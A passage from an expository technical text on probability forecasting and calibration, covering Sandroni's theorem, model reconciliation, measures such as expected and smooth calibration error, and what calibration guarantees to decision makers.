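whatever values $p^*$ takes. Passing this test means being close to $p^*$, which no efficient predictor can achieve if, for example, a good cipher determines the outcomes.

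Nobody could run the test anyway, because it requires comparing our predictor's squared error with that of $p^*$, which we don't know. We can estimate our predictor's squared error, since it equals how often the test outputs 0 for that predictor. We can also compare two predictors that we have, and the most useful reply to the puzzle relies on this.

### Tests that true probabilities pass

Unlike the tests in OI, a test in the forecasting literature examines a sequence of forecasts and outcomes, and the forecasts either pass or fail. True probabilities must pass with high probability, whatever they are. Otherwise a failure would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

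This requirement makes the tests much weaker. Suppose true probabilities pass a test with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ in every possible world. In the simulated world, $p$ gives the true probabilities, so $p$ with simulated outcomes passes almost always, as does $p^*$ with real outcomes. Comparing $p$ on real outcomes with either one therefore gives nearly the same result. Dwork and colleagues show that outcome and prediction indistinguishability are equivalent for such tests, up to a factor of three in the tolerance. The squared-error test doesn't meet the requirement, because even true probabilities have a large squared error in a noisy world.

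The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster can pass such tests without knowing anything about nature. The forecaster knows the test, sees each outcome before making the next forecast and may choose forecasts at random. As Dwork and colleagues state the theorem, if true probabilities pass a test with at least some probability, such as 0.95, whatever nature does, then there is a forecasting method that also passes with at least that probability, whatever nature does.

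The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster who knew nature's strategy could state the true probabilities and pass. A minimax theorem implies that some randomized strategy does as well without this knowledge. The proof shows that this strategy exists but doesn't construct it.

A forecaster can pass a very weak test with a simpler method. Suppose the test requires only that the average forecast be close to the frequency of rain. The forecaster can give a probability of 1 after a rainy day and 0 after a dry one. The sum of the forecasts then differs from the number of rainy days by at most 1, so over 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.001 of the frequency of rain. This works in any climate and requires no understanding of weather.

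Passing a calibration test is therefore not evidence of knowledge by itself, since informed and ignorant forecasters can both pass. Failing is still evidence against a forecaster. Sandroni's theorem concerns forecasts made one after another with feedback, but a predictor fixed in advance can also pass without distinguishing between cases, by forecasting the base rate for all of them. A fixed predictor that is also calibrated within many groups does contain information about the outcome rates of those groups, but it may still be wrong about the individuals in them.

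The theorem applies to tests of one forecaster at a time. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) contrasts it with two 2008 results, one by Al-Najjar and Weinstein and the other by Feinberg and Stewart. These show that a comparative test can distinguish a forecaster who states the true probabilities from one who does not. Feinberg and Stewart's test uses the days on which the forecasters gave a particular pair of forecasts, such as 0.6 and 0.3. If there are many such days, the frequency of rain on them will be evidence against at least one forecaster.

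### Collecting richer records

Dwork and colleagues respond to the puzzle by adding information to the records. They point out that a record can identify a person uniquely and still lack the relevant information. A genome identifies almost anyone who isn't an identical twin, but a lender can't use it to predict who will repay. If somebody collects new features, we can add them to the records, add tests that use them, and keep updating the current predictor.

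The earlier bound of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates then covers all the enrichments together, if we measure the distance to the Bayes predictor for the richest records anyone will use. In the weather example, giving the season forecaster the wind direction and tests for the four kinds of day would move the forecasts towards 0.45, 0.75, 0.15 and 0.45, if the tolerance is well below 0.0375.

Predictions improve on average, but the bound limits only the number of corrections and doesn't guarantee that they reach $p^*$. The updates stop when no test in the class succeeds, which can happen while the predictions are still far from $p^*$. The patient's prediction may also change with every enrichment, just as a forecast of 0.7 could become 1 or 0 once a barometer reading became available, so no prediction can be identified as final.

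### Making two models agree

Roth and colleagues use disagreement between models as a source of new tests. Two people accept the same data but have different models, $f_1$ and $f_2$. They choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for differences between the models' predictions and a fraction $\alpha$ of the population on which they will allow larger differences. The procedure, Reconcile, works as follows.

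1. Find all cases where the two predictions differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If they make up less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, stop.
2. Split them into the cases where $f_1$ is higher and those where $f_2$ is higher.
3. For each group and each model, multiply the size of the group by the squared gap between the model's average prediction and the outcome frequency. Choose the group and model with the largest product.
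4. Shift that model's predictions on that group by a constant so that their average matches the outcome frequency, and go back to step 1.

At least one of the two groups contains a fraction $\alpha/2$ of the population. The models' average predictions for it differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so at least one average is off by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. Correcting an average that is off by $\Delta$ on a group of size $\mu$ lowers the squared error by $\mu\Delta^2$, which here is at least

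$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2 = \frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, and it ends only when the models agree. Dawid's argument about two valid forecasters also used the cases on which they differ, but it needed an infinite sequence. Reconcile needs on the order of $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$ fresh cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of how complex the models are. Even estimating the outcome rate of a single group of size $\alpha$ to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ cases.

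We can apply this to the two weather forecasters with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They differ by 0.3 on autumn days with an east wind and on spring days with a west wind. Four corrections, two for each forecaster, bring every forecast on those days to 0.45. The forecasters now agree on every day, but both still give 0.6 on autumn days with a west wind, when it rains 75 percent of the time, and 0.3 on spring days with an east wind, when it rains 15 percent of the time. The procedure never checked these forecasts because the forecasters never disagreed on those days.

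The corrected forecasters are no longer calibrated, because it rains on 75 percent of the days that now get a forecast of 0.6. A calibration test would detect this error, and correcting it would complete the repair in this example. Roth and colleagues state explicitly that they guarantee agreement, not truth. The corrections reduce squared error, but they stop as soon as the available models agree.

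Roth and colleagues' result does count against the idea that the data can leave us with two equally good models that conflict about many people. Machine-learning researchers often find such pairs, which they call predictive multiplicity. Roth and colleagues explain that it arises when researchers restrict the search to a fixed class of models, such as shallow decision trees. When two equally accurate models have large disagreements, one can use those disagreements to build a better model, though it may lie outside the class.

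Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, therefore separate the traditional problem, which concerns a single forecast, from the problem for a model that makes many forecasts. They consider only the second problem solved.

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on five data sets on topics such as income, credit and reoffending. They paired models whose squared errors differed by at most 0.05 but whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5 percent of people. Every run ended within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. In nearly all cases, no disagreements above 0.2 remained.

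When Behzad and colleagues reconciled more than two models, the result depended on the order in which they did it. On one income data set, the final squared error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. So a person's final prediction can depend on an arbitrary choice, which is what reconciliation was supposed to remove. One could reconcile the two results with each other, but this would again guarantee only that they agree.

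Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, one of the 1 percent of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They admit they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. Because there are few such people, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours them. More data can shrink this group, but the bound on the number of cases needed grows as $1/\alpha^3$, where $\alpha$ is the group's share of the population, so going from 5 percent to 1 percent takes about 125 times as many cases.

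## How should miscalibration be measured?

Few real predictors are perfectly calibrated, so comparing them requires a number for how far each one is from perfect calibration. One obvious measure is the largest distinguishing advantage that any test in a chosen class achieves. For calibration, the tests receive only the prediction and the outcome, and each test's advantage depends on the test only through a single function of the prediction.

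### From tests to weights

Let $f(v, y)$ be the score, between 0 and 1, that a test gives to a case with prediction $v$ and outcome $y$. The *weight* of the test at $v$ is the difference that the outcome makes to this score:

$$w(v) = f(v,1) - f(v,0).$$

By the earlier formula for the advantage of a test, $f$ has the advantage $|\mathbb{E}[w(p)\,(p^* - p)]|$, where $p$ and $p^*$ are short for $p(x)$ and $p^*(x)$. For every fixed $x$, the weight is constant and the real outcomes average $p^*(x)$, so we can replace $p^*$ by $y^*$:

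$$\text{advantage of } f = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(p)\,(y^* - p)\big]\Big|.$$

This expression contains neither $p^*$ nor simulated outcomes, so an auditor can estimate the advantage from past predictions and outcomes without flipping any coins.

Every weight function $w$ with values between −1 and 1 also comes from some test. Where $w(v)$ is positive, the test assigns a score of $w(v)$ to outcome 1 and a score of 0 to outcome 0. Where $w(v)$ is negative, it assigns a score of $-w(v)$ to outcome 0 and a score of 0 to outcome 1. So choosing a class of tests amounts to choosing a class $W$ of weights, and Gopalan and Hu call the largest advantage over $W$ the *weighted calibration error*.

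Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.7 were calibrated over 100 days, with rain on 12 of the 60 days given 0.2 and 28 of the 40 days given 0.7. If a more extreme forecaster says 0.1 and 0.85 instead, the first group has 6 more rainy days than forecast and the second has 6 fewer. A constant weight of 1 adds the two errors, which cancel, so its advantage is 0. A weight of 1 at 0.1 and −1 at 0.85 stops them from cancelling, so its advantage is 12/100, or 0.12. The measured miscalibration therefore depends on how freely the weights may vary from one prediction to the next.

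### All bounded weights

Suppose first that $W$ contains every function with values between −1 and 1. We can then choose $w(v)$ separately for every $v$, and the best choice is 1 where outcomes are more frequent than predicted and −1 where they are less frequent. With these signs every gap counts as positive, which gives

$$\max_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[w(p)(y^* - p)\big] = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid p] - p\,\Big|,$$

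which is the expected calibration error (ECE), the most popular measure in machine learning.

ECE also equals the *total variation distance* between the real pairs $(p, y^*)$ and the simulated pairs $(p, y^p)$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. An event here is a set of pairs. The test that outputs 1 on this set has a weight with values −1, 0 and 1, so the difference cannot exceed the ECE. The difference equals the ECE for the event that contains $(v, 1)$ wherever outcome 1 is more frequent than predicted and $(v, 0)$ wherever it is less frequent. For the extreme forecaster, this event is rain after a forecast of 0.1 or a dry day after a forecast of 0.85. It occurs on 12 + 12 = 24 real days and on an average of 6 + 6 = 12 simulated days, a difference of 0.12.

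One of ECE's two serious faults is that a tiny change in the predictions can change it enormously. Suppose half of all cases are of type $a$, with outcome always 0, and half are of type $b$, with outcome always 1. A predictor that predicts 1/2 for every case is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. Changing the prediction to 0.499 for $a$ and 0.501 for $b$ raises the ECE to 0.499, because the outcome is now always 0 when the prediction is 0.499 and always 1 when it is 0.501. Smaller shifts would bring the ECE even closer to 1/2.

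The jump is meaningful, because anyone who noticed the pattern could now predict every outcome. Calibration decision loss, covered in the next section, measures what such a person would gain by not taking the predictions at face value. But 0.499 is a strange measure of how far this predictor is from being calibrated, since rounding its predictions to two decimals would make it perfectly calibrated.

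The other fault is that no fixed number of cases is enough to estimate ECE. Imagine $N$ different, equally common predictions, all within 0.001 of 1/2. In one world, every outcome is a fair coin flip, so the ECE is at most 0.001. In another, a single coin flip made in advance fixes the outcome of every case with the same prediction, so the ECE is about 1/2. Until some prediction occurs twice, the data from both worlds look like fair coin flips. With a million different predictions, a sample of 100 cases has only about a 0.5 percent chance of containing a repeat. In general, it takes on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ cases to tell the worlds apart, and $N$ can be as large as we like.

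The usual formula for ECE does badly when each prediction occurs only once. The outcome frequency for each prediction is then the single outcome, so the formula returns the average of $|y^* - p|$. For a perfectly calibrated predictor with predictions near 1/2, this average is about 1/2.

One could rule out the second world by assumption. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang et al., 2023) shows that detecting miscalibration from a finite sample is possible only if the outcome frequency is a sufficiently smooth function of the prediction, and constructs an optimal test for that case. This assumption about nature is often plausible, but the two worlds show that a modest sample may be unable to confirm it.

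### Binning

In practice, people estimate ECE by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the outcome frequency there. For bins $I_1, \dots, I_m$, the *binned ECE* is

$$\sum_{j=1}^m \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[p \in I_j]\,(y^* - p)\big]\Big|.$$

The binned ECE can be estimated from a sample, but it depends on the choice of bins. Take the predictions 0.499 and 0.501 again, with $m$ bins of equal width. If $m$ is even, such as 10, a bin boundary at 1/2 separates the two predictions, and the binned ECE is 0.499. If $m$ is odd and less than 500, such as 11, both predictions fall into the middle bin, their errors cancel, and the binned ECE is 0.

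This problem also arises in practice. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two experimental studies in which the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated. The paper also notes that a neural network is likely to give every individual a different prediction, so its ECE may greatly overstate its distance from calibration.

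The number of bins also matters because of random error. Suppose a predictor is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds 100 cases with predictions near 1/2. The outcome frequency in that bin will typically differ from the average prediction by about 0.04. With 10 cases per bin, the typical difference is about 0.13. Narrow bins, which hold fewer cases, can therefore make a calibrated predictor look miscalibrated. Wide bins reduce this random error but can hide real miscalibration, because errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin.

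### Slowly changing weights

The weight behind the jump of the ECE is −1 at 0.499 and 1 at 0.501. We can exclude such weights by limiting how fast $w$ may change. A function is *1-Lipschitz* if $|w(u) - w(v)| \le |u - v|$ for all $u$ and $v$. The *smooth calibration error* of a predictor is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(p) = \max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[w(p)\,(y^* - p)\big],$$

where the maximum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. Kakade and Foster introduced it in 2008 under the name "weak calibration". The maximum slope of 1 is a convention, and Gopalan and Hu note that allowing a slope of $L > 1$ raises the error by at most a factor of $L$.

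For the predictions 0.499 and 0.501, the expectation is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.499 \cdot (w(0.501) - w(0.499))$. The two weights differ by at most 0.002, so the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005. For the extreme forecaster, the weights at 0.1 and 0.85 can differ by up to 0.75, so the error is $0.06 \cdot 0.75 = 0.045$, compared with an ECE of 0.12. Errors of opposite sign therefore mostly cancel when the predictions are close together, but still count when they are far apart.

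A small change in the predictions can no longer have a large effect. Suppose we replace $p_1$ by $p_2$, and let $d = \mathbb{E}|p_1(x) - p_2(x)|$ be the average change. We make the replacement in two steps.

1. Change $y^* - p_1$ to $y^* - p_2$ but keep the weight $w(p_1)$. Weights are at most 1 in size, so the expectation changes by at most $d$.
2. Change the weight from $w(p_1)$ to $w(p_2)$. The weight of each case changes by at most $|p_1(x) - p_2(x)|$, and $|y^* - p_2|$ is at most 1, so the expectation again changes by at most $d$.

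This holds for every allowed $w$, so the smooth calibration error changes by at most $2d$.

ECE is the total variation distance between the real and simulated pairs. Smooth calibration error corresponds to the *earth mover's distance*. If the real distribution is piles of earth, one at each pair $(v, y)$, this distance is the least total work needed to rearrange them into the simulated distribution. Moving a unit of earth from $(v, y)$ to $(v', y')$ takes $|v - v'| + |y - y'|$ work. Total variation distance instead counts 1 for each unit of earth moved, however short the move.

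In the example, the real pile at prediction 0.499 contains only 0s, and the real pile at 0.501 contains only 1s. In the simulation, both piles are mixed almost evenly. Mixing the real piles with the least work means exchanging about half of each over a distance of 0.002. About half of all the earth moves, so the total work is about 0.001, twice the smooth calibration error.

Gopalan and Hu prove that the two quantities never differ by more than this:

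$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{EMD} \;\le\; \mathrm{smCE}(p) \;\le\; \mathrm{EMD},$$

where EMD is the earth mover's distance between the real and the simulated pairs. The proof uses a classical duality theorem, by which EMD is the largest difference in averages over functions $f(v,y)$ that change no faster than the cost of a move. For such a function, $w(v) = f(v,1) - f(v,0)$ lies between −1 and 1, because changing the outcome costs 1. It has slope at most 2, because each of the two terms has slope at most 1. Halving $w$ gives an allowed weight, so EMD is at most $2\,\mathrm{smCE}$. In the other direction, if $w$ is an allowed weight, then $w(v)\,y$ changes no faster than the cost of a move, so smCE is at most EMD.

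Estimating the smooth calibration error is also efficient. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) gives the known bound that $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ cases are enough to estimate it to within $\varepsilon$, however many different predictions there are. The two worlds with $N$ predictions near 1/2 cause no difficulty, because a slowly changing weight is almost constant on all of them and the smooth calibration error is close to 0 in both. For a given sample, a computer can find the best weight by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Błasiok and colleagues gave the first such algorithm.

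### Polynomial, kernel and interval weights

Other classes of weights lead to other measures.

*Low-degree calibration* uses polynomials up to a fixed degree as weights. With degree 1, the weights are straight lines. They detect errors that tend to rise or fall with the prediction, such as those of the extreme forecaster, but can miss a predictor that is too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends. Low-degree polynomials change fairly slowly, and their main advantage, according to Gopalan and Hu, is that the error stays easy to compute when there are more than two possible outcomes.

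*Kernel calibration* uses a function $K(u, v)$ that says how similar two predictions are. Let $e_i = y_i - v_i$ be the difference between the outcome and the prediction in case $i$. For $n$ cases, the kernel calibration error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(v_i, v_j)\,e_i\,e_j\Big)^{1/2}.$$

If cases with similar predictions tend to have errors of the same sign, the products of those errors are positive and the sum is large. The formula gives the largest advantage over a class of weights that depends on $K$. It is differentiable, so it can also serve as a penalty while a neural network trains, which was its original purpose. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the Laplace kernel, $K(u,v) = e^{-|u-v|}$, gives a sound measure. The Gaussian kernel, equally common in machine learning, does not, because the error it gives can be far too small when a predictor is far from calibrated.

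*Interval weights* are 1 for predictions in some interval and 0 elsewhere. The advantage of an interval weight is the absolute total error in that interval, and binned ECE is the sum of these advantages over the bins. The largest advantage over all intervals is easy to estimate, but it can jump, as the ECE can, because the weights change abruptly at the ends of the interval. Interval weights are still useful because many decisions depend on whether a prediction exceeds a threshold.

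The following table shows the values for the predictor that assigns 0.499 to $a$ and 0.501 to $b$. All would be 0 if both predictions were exactly 1/2.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| ECE (all bounded weights) | 0.499 |
| Binned ECE, 10 bins | 0.499 |
| Binned ECE, 11 bins | 0 |
| Interval weights | 0.25 |
| Laplace kernel | 0.016 |
| Polynomials of degree 1 | 0.001 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0005 |

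Whether an auditor can determine each of these from data depends on how hard its class of weights is to learn. *Auditing* a class $W$ means deciding from past predictions and outcomes whether its weighted calibration error is 0 or above some $\alpha$. The auditor looks for a function in $W$ that is positive where the errors $y^* - p$ tend to be positive and negative where they tend to be negative. This is closely related to agnostic learning, which also made it hard to find a successful test among groups of patients. The search is much easier here because the function's input is a single number instead of a whole medical record. For interval weights, for example, the auditor can sort the cases by prediction and check every interval.

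The class of all bounded weights cannot be learned from a fixed number of cases. If every prediction in the sample is different, the class contains a function that matches the sign of every error, including errors due purely to chance, so a perfect match in the sample is not evidence of a real advantage.

### The distance to the nearest calibrated predictor

With values from 0 to 0.499 for the same predictor, one would like to know what these measures are supposed to approximate. Błasiok and colleagues propose the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor,

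$$\mathrm{dCE}(p) = \min_{q \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|p(x) - q(x)|.$$

For the predictions 0.499 and 0.501, the nearest calibrated predictor is the constant 1/2, so the distance is 0.001. ECE is the distance to a particular calibrated predictor, which replaces each prediction with the outcome frequency among the cases that received it. In the example, this predictor assigns 0 to $a$ and 1 to $b$. ECE is therefore never smaller than the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor, but it can be much larger.

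Błasiok and colleagues call a measure *consistent* if it lies between constant multiples of fixed powers of the predictor's distance from calibration. A consistent measure is small exactly when the predictor is nearly calibrated. ECE fails because it can be near 1/2 for a predictor that is very close to calibrated, and binned ECE fails because it can be 0 for a predictor that isn't calibrated. Squared error also fails, since a perfectly calibrated forecast of 1/2 for a fair coin has a squared error of 0.25. Smooth calibration error and the Laplace kernel error are consistent.

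The distance has a drawback that the measures based on weights don't have. It depends on the cases themselves, because the nearest calibrated predictor may treat two cases differently even if $p$ gives them the same prediction. Many different worlds can produce the same distribution of predictions and outcomes, and the distance may not be the same in all of them. Błasiok and colleagues therefore define two further quantities, which depend only on that distribution:

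- The *upper distance* is the largest distance to calibration in any world that produces the same predictions and outcomes. It equals the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor that one can get by post-processing, meaning that one replaces each prediction by a function of that prediction. Post-processing is possible in all of these worlds, and if all cases with the same prediction are identical, nothing else is.
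- The *lower distance* is the smallest distance in any such world.

Smooth calibration error is always between half the lower distance and twice the lower distance. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple proof. The main step is to show that the lower distance equals the earth mover's distance from the real prediction-outcome pairs to the nearest calibrated distribution of pairs. The earth mover's distance allows outcomes to change, whereas a new predictor can only change predictions, but the two distances are equal because changing outcomes never reduces the distance. For example, suppose the forecast is 0.5 on 100 days and it rains on 40 of them. Turning 10 dry days into rainy ones repairs the calibration with a total change of 10. Lowering the forecast to 0 on 20 of the dry days leaves 40 rainy and 40 dry days at 0.5, and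 the total change is again 20 × 0.5 = 10. Lowering the forecast to 0.4 on all 100 days also gives a total change of 10.

The simulated pairs are a calibrated distribution, and their earth mover's distance from the real pairs is at most twice the smooth calibration error, so the distance to the nearest calibrated distribution is also at most twice that error. Conversely, any calibrated distribution has a smooth calibration error of 0, so by the two-step argument for stability, a distribution at earth mover's distance $d$ from it has a smooth calibration error of at most $2d$.

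### The same data at two distances

Gopalan and Hu use an example with four kinds of cases to show how far apart the possible distances can be. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients are given a 0.375 chance of survival and the other 500 are given a 0.625 chance. In each group, 250 patients survive. The predictions differ from 1/2 by $\delta = \varepsilon/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.125 here because the example's parameter $\varepsilon$ is set to 0.1.

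In one world that fits these data, every patient has a survival chance of exactly 1/2. Any group of patients then has an average of 1/2, so the constant 1/2 is the only calibrated predictor, and the distance is 0.125. In another world, the patients are of four kinds:

| Patients | True chance of survival | Prediction | Nearest calibrated predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
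| 100 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

On average, 150 + 100 = 250 of the 500 patients with prediction 0.375 survive, as do 0 + 250 = 250 of those with prediction 0.625. The predictions and outcomes therefore have the same distribution as in the first world. But in this world we can calibrate the predictor by changing the predictions of only 200 patients. The predictor in the last column assigns 0.5 to 100 patients who will certainly survive and 100 who certainly won't, and gives the others their true probabilities of survival. It differs from the original by 0.125 for a fifth of the patients, so the distance is $0.2 \cdot 0.125 = 0.025$.

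No measure based only on predictions and outcomes can distinguish a distance of 0.125 from one of 0.025 here, however many patients there are. The two distances are $\delta$ and $2\varepsilon\delta$, so their ratio grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. They are roughly $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon^2$, and the gap is quadratic in the sense that the smaller distance scales roughly with the square of the larger. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they are about 0.01 and 0.0002.

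Błasiok and colleagues prove that it can't be worse than quadratic:

$$\text{lower distance} \;\le\; \mathrm{dCE}(p) \;\le\; \text{upper distance} \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\text{lower distance}}.$$

The proof of the last inequality puts binning to good use. If we replace all predictions in a bin by the outcome frequency in that bin, we get a calibrated predictor by post-processing. Each prediction moves by at most the width of the bin plus the gap between the bin's average prediction and its outcome frequency. The upper distance is therefore at most

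$$\text{binned ECE} + \text{bin width}$$

for every choice of bins. The smallest value of this sum over all choices is the *interval calibration error*.

We still need to find good bins. Let $d$ be the lower distance, take a world where it is the true distance, and let $q$ be the nearest calibrated predictor there. Use bins of width $\beta$ and shift their boundaries by a random amount. A boundary then falls between $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ with probability at most $|p(x) - q(x)|/\beta$, so on average $p$ and $q$ put at most a fraction $d/\beta$ of the cases into different bins. Since $q$ has no binned error, the binned error of $p$ is at most $d + 2d/\beta$. Adding the bin width $\beta$ and choosing $\beta = \sqrt{2d}$ gives a total of at most $4\sqrt{d}$.

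### Can one estimate the distance more precisely?

The example with four kinds of patients shows that predictions and outcomes alone cannot give a better estimate of the true distance. The upper distance depends only on the distribution of predictions and outcomes, so the example does not rule out a better estimate of it. Błasiok and colleagues left open whether one exists. Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2026 that no method can estimate the upper distance better than within a quadratic factor unless the number of cases it uses depends on the number of distinct predictions.

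Their construction adds a different tiny random amount to each prediction in an example like the one above, producing $k$ distinct predictions near 0.375 and 0.625. The upper distance is still about 0.125 in the world where everyone has a survival chance of 1/2, but it falls to about 0.025 in the other world. There, each prediction now belongs to only one of the four kinds of patients, so some post-processing function changes exactly the right predictions to 0.5.

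To find this function, however, we would have to know which predictions belong to which kind, and the random amounts don't show this. If a prediction occurs only once in the sample, its outcome looks like a fair coin flip in both worlds. We therefore need repeated predictions to tell the worlds apart, and with $k$ distinct predictions, getting repeats takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ cases, as with ECE. That is about 1,000 cases for a million distinct predictions, and $k$ can be arbitrarily large.

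An auditor who also has the patients' records can in principle determine the true distance, but Qiao proves that computing it exactly is also hard. The problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, even for someone who knows the true probability of every case. Any division of the cases into groups gives a calibrated predictor, which assigns each group its outcome frequency, and every calibrated predictor arises this way. Finding the nearest one therefore means finding the best grouping, and even ten cases can be grouped in 115,975 ways. An efficient algorithm does exist if all cases are equally common and each record fully determines its outcome, but the problem is hard again if either condition is dropped.

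Estimating the distance to within $\varepsilon$ from a sample takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon$ cases, where $N$ is the number of possible records. For a million records and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 10,000 cases, compared with about 100 for the smooth calibration error, ignoring constant factors. With a smaller sample of about $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases, the computed distance is unlikely to exceed the true distance by more than $\varepsilon$, so a large value is good evidence of miscalibration. A small value is not good evidence of calibration, because it may be far below the true distance.

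For practical work, Błasiok and colleagues recommend the Laplace kernel error or the interval calibration error. People who want to keep using binned ECE should shift all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the result. With 11 unshifted bins, the predictions 0.499 and 0.501 get a misleading score of 0, and adding the width raises it to 0.09. This is far above the true distance from calibration, 0.001, but apart from sampling error, the corrected score is never below that distance.

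## What does calibration promise someone who acts on the predictions?

Someone who acts on predictions usually cares less about how far the predictions are from calibration than about how much the miscalibration harms their decisions, and that harm depends on the decision. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of calm days and 80 percent of windy days, and both are equally common. Three forecasters can all tell calm days from windy ones. The calibrated forecaster says 0.2 on calm days and 0.8 on windy days, the timid one says 0.4 and 0.6, and the overconfident one says 0 and 1. The timid and overconfident forecasters both have an ECE of 0.2.

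Three people use these forecasts to decide whether to carry an umbrella. A commuter gets a payoff of 1 for carrying it on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise, so the commuter's threshold is 0.5. The other two are the walkers from earlier examples. One loses 0.1 by carrying the umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet, so that walker's threshold is 0.1. The other loses 1 and 3 in the same cases, so the threshold is 0.25.

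| Forecasts | Commuter's average payoff | Average cost, threshold 0.1 | Average cost, threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of the timid forecaster and points out that its miscalibration does not make the commuter worse off. Correcting the forecasts from 0.4 to 0.2 and from 0.6 to 0.8 would not change any of the commuter's actions, because each forecast would stay on the same side of 0.5. The correction would help the walker with the threshold at 0.25, who now carries the umbrella every day.

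The overconfident forecaster is an example from *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023). Its squared error is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast of 0.5. Yet the walker with the threshold at 0.1 would be better off with the constant forecast, carrying the umbrella every day for an average loss of 0.05. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any single bounded proper loss, a forecaster can do as well as the constant forecast on that loss and still leave some decision maker clearly worse off.

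### No surprises and no regret

The calibrated forecaster has the best value in every column. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues describe two guarantees that a perfectly calibrated predictor gives to anyone who best responds to it:

- *No surprises*: the average payoff is what it would be if every prediction were the true probability.
- *No regret*: no other rule for choosing an action from the prediction has a higher average payoff.

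Write $u(a, y)$ for the payoff of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and $a^*(v)$ for the best response to the prediction $v$. The absence of surprises follows from the lemma that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs $(p, y^*)$ and $(p, y^p)$ have the same distribution. Under any rule $r$ that chooses an action from the prediction, the payoff depends only on the pair of prediction and outcome, so its average is the same in the real and the simulated world:

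$$\mathbb{E}[u(r(p), y^*)] = \mathbb{E}[u(r(p), y^p)].$$

To prove that there is no regret, we move from the real world to the simulated one and back:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(r(p), y^*)] = \mathbb{E}[u(r(p), y^p)] \le \mathbb{E}[u(a^*(p), y^p)] = \mathbb{E}[u(a^*(p), y^*)].$$

The two equalities hold because there are no surprises under either $r$ or the best response. The inequality holds because the predictions are the true probabilities in the simulated world, where best responding is optimal by definition.

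Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, work this out for the commuter and the calibrated forecaster. The commuter leaves the umbrella at home when the forecast is 0.2 and carries it when the forecast is 0.8. Each action is right on 80 percent of the days concerned, so the average payoff is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0.8 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.8 = 0.80,$$

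which is also what the forecasts lead the commuter to expect. Only three other rules are possible. Always carrying the umbrella and never carrying it both have an average payoff of 0.50, and doing the opposite of the best response has 0.20.

For a single decision task, either guarantee can hold without the other. With the timid forecaster, the commuter has no regret but is surprised, expecting an average payoff of 0.60 and getting 0.80. Suppose instead that it rains on 60 percent of the days with forecast 0.4 and on 80 percent of those with forecast 0.6. The commuter expects 0.60 and gets (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.60, so there is no surprise on average. But there is regret, because carrying the umbrella every day would have brought (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.70.

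### Why only calibrated predictors can be trusted for every task

If best responding to a predictor leaves no regret in any decision task, the predictor must be perfectly calibrated. Bairaktari and colleagues trace this equivalence to a 1997 paper by Foster and Vohra. The proof that Gopalan and Hu give needs only one task. Its actions are the numbers between 0 and 1, and its payoff is

$$u(a, y) = 1 - (a - y)^2.$$

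Squared error is proper, so the best response to a prediction $v$ is the action $v$. Let $q$ be the outcome frequency among the cases with this prediction. By the formula for the expected squared error, the action $v$ has an average payoff of $1 - (v-q)^2 - q(1-q)$ on these cases, while the action $q$ has $1 - q(1-q)$. Switching from $v$ to $q$ therefore raises the average payoff by $(v-q)^2$. If no such switch raises the payoff, then $q = v$ for every prediction, which is the definition of perfect calibration.

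### Surprises as a test

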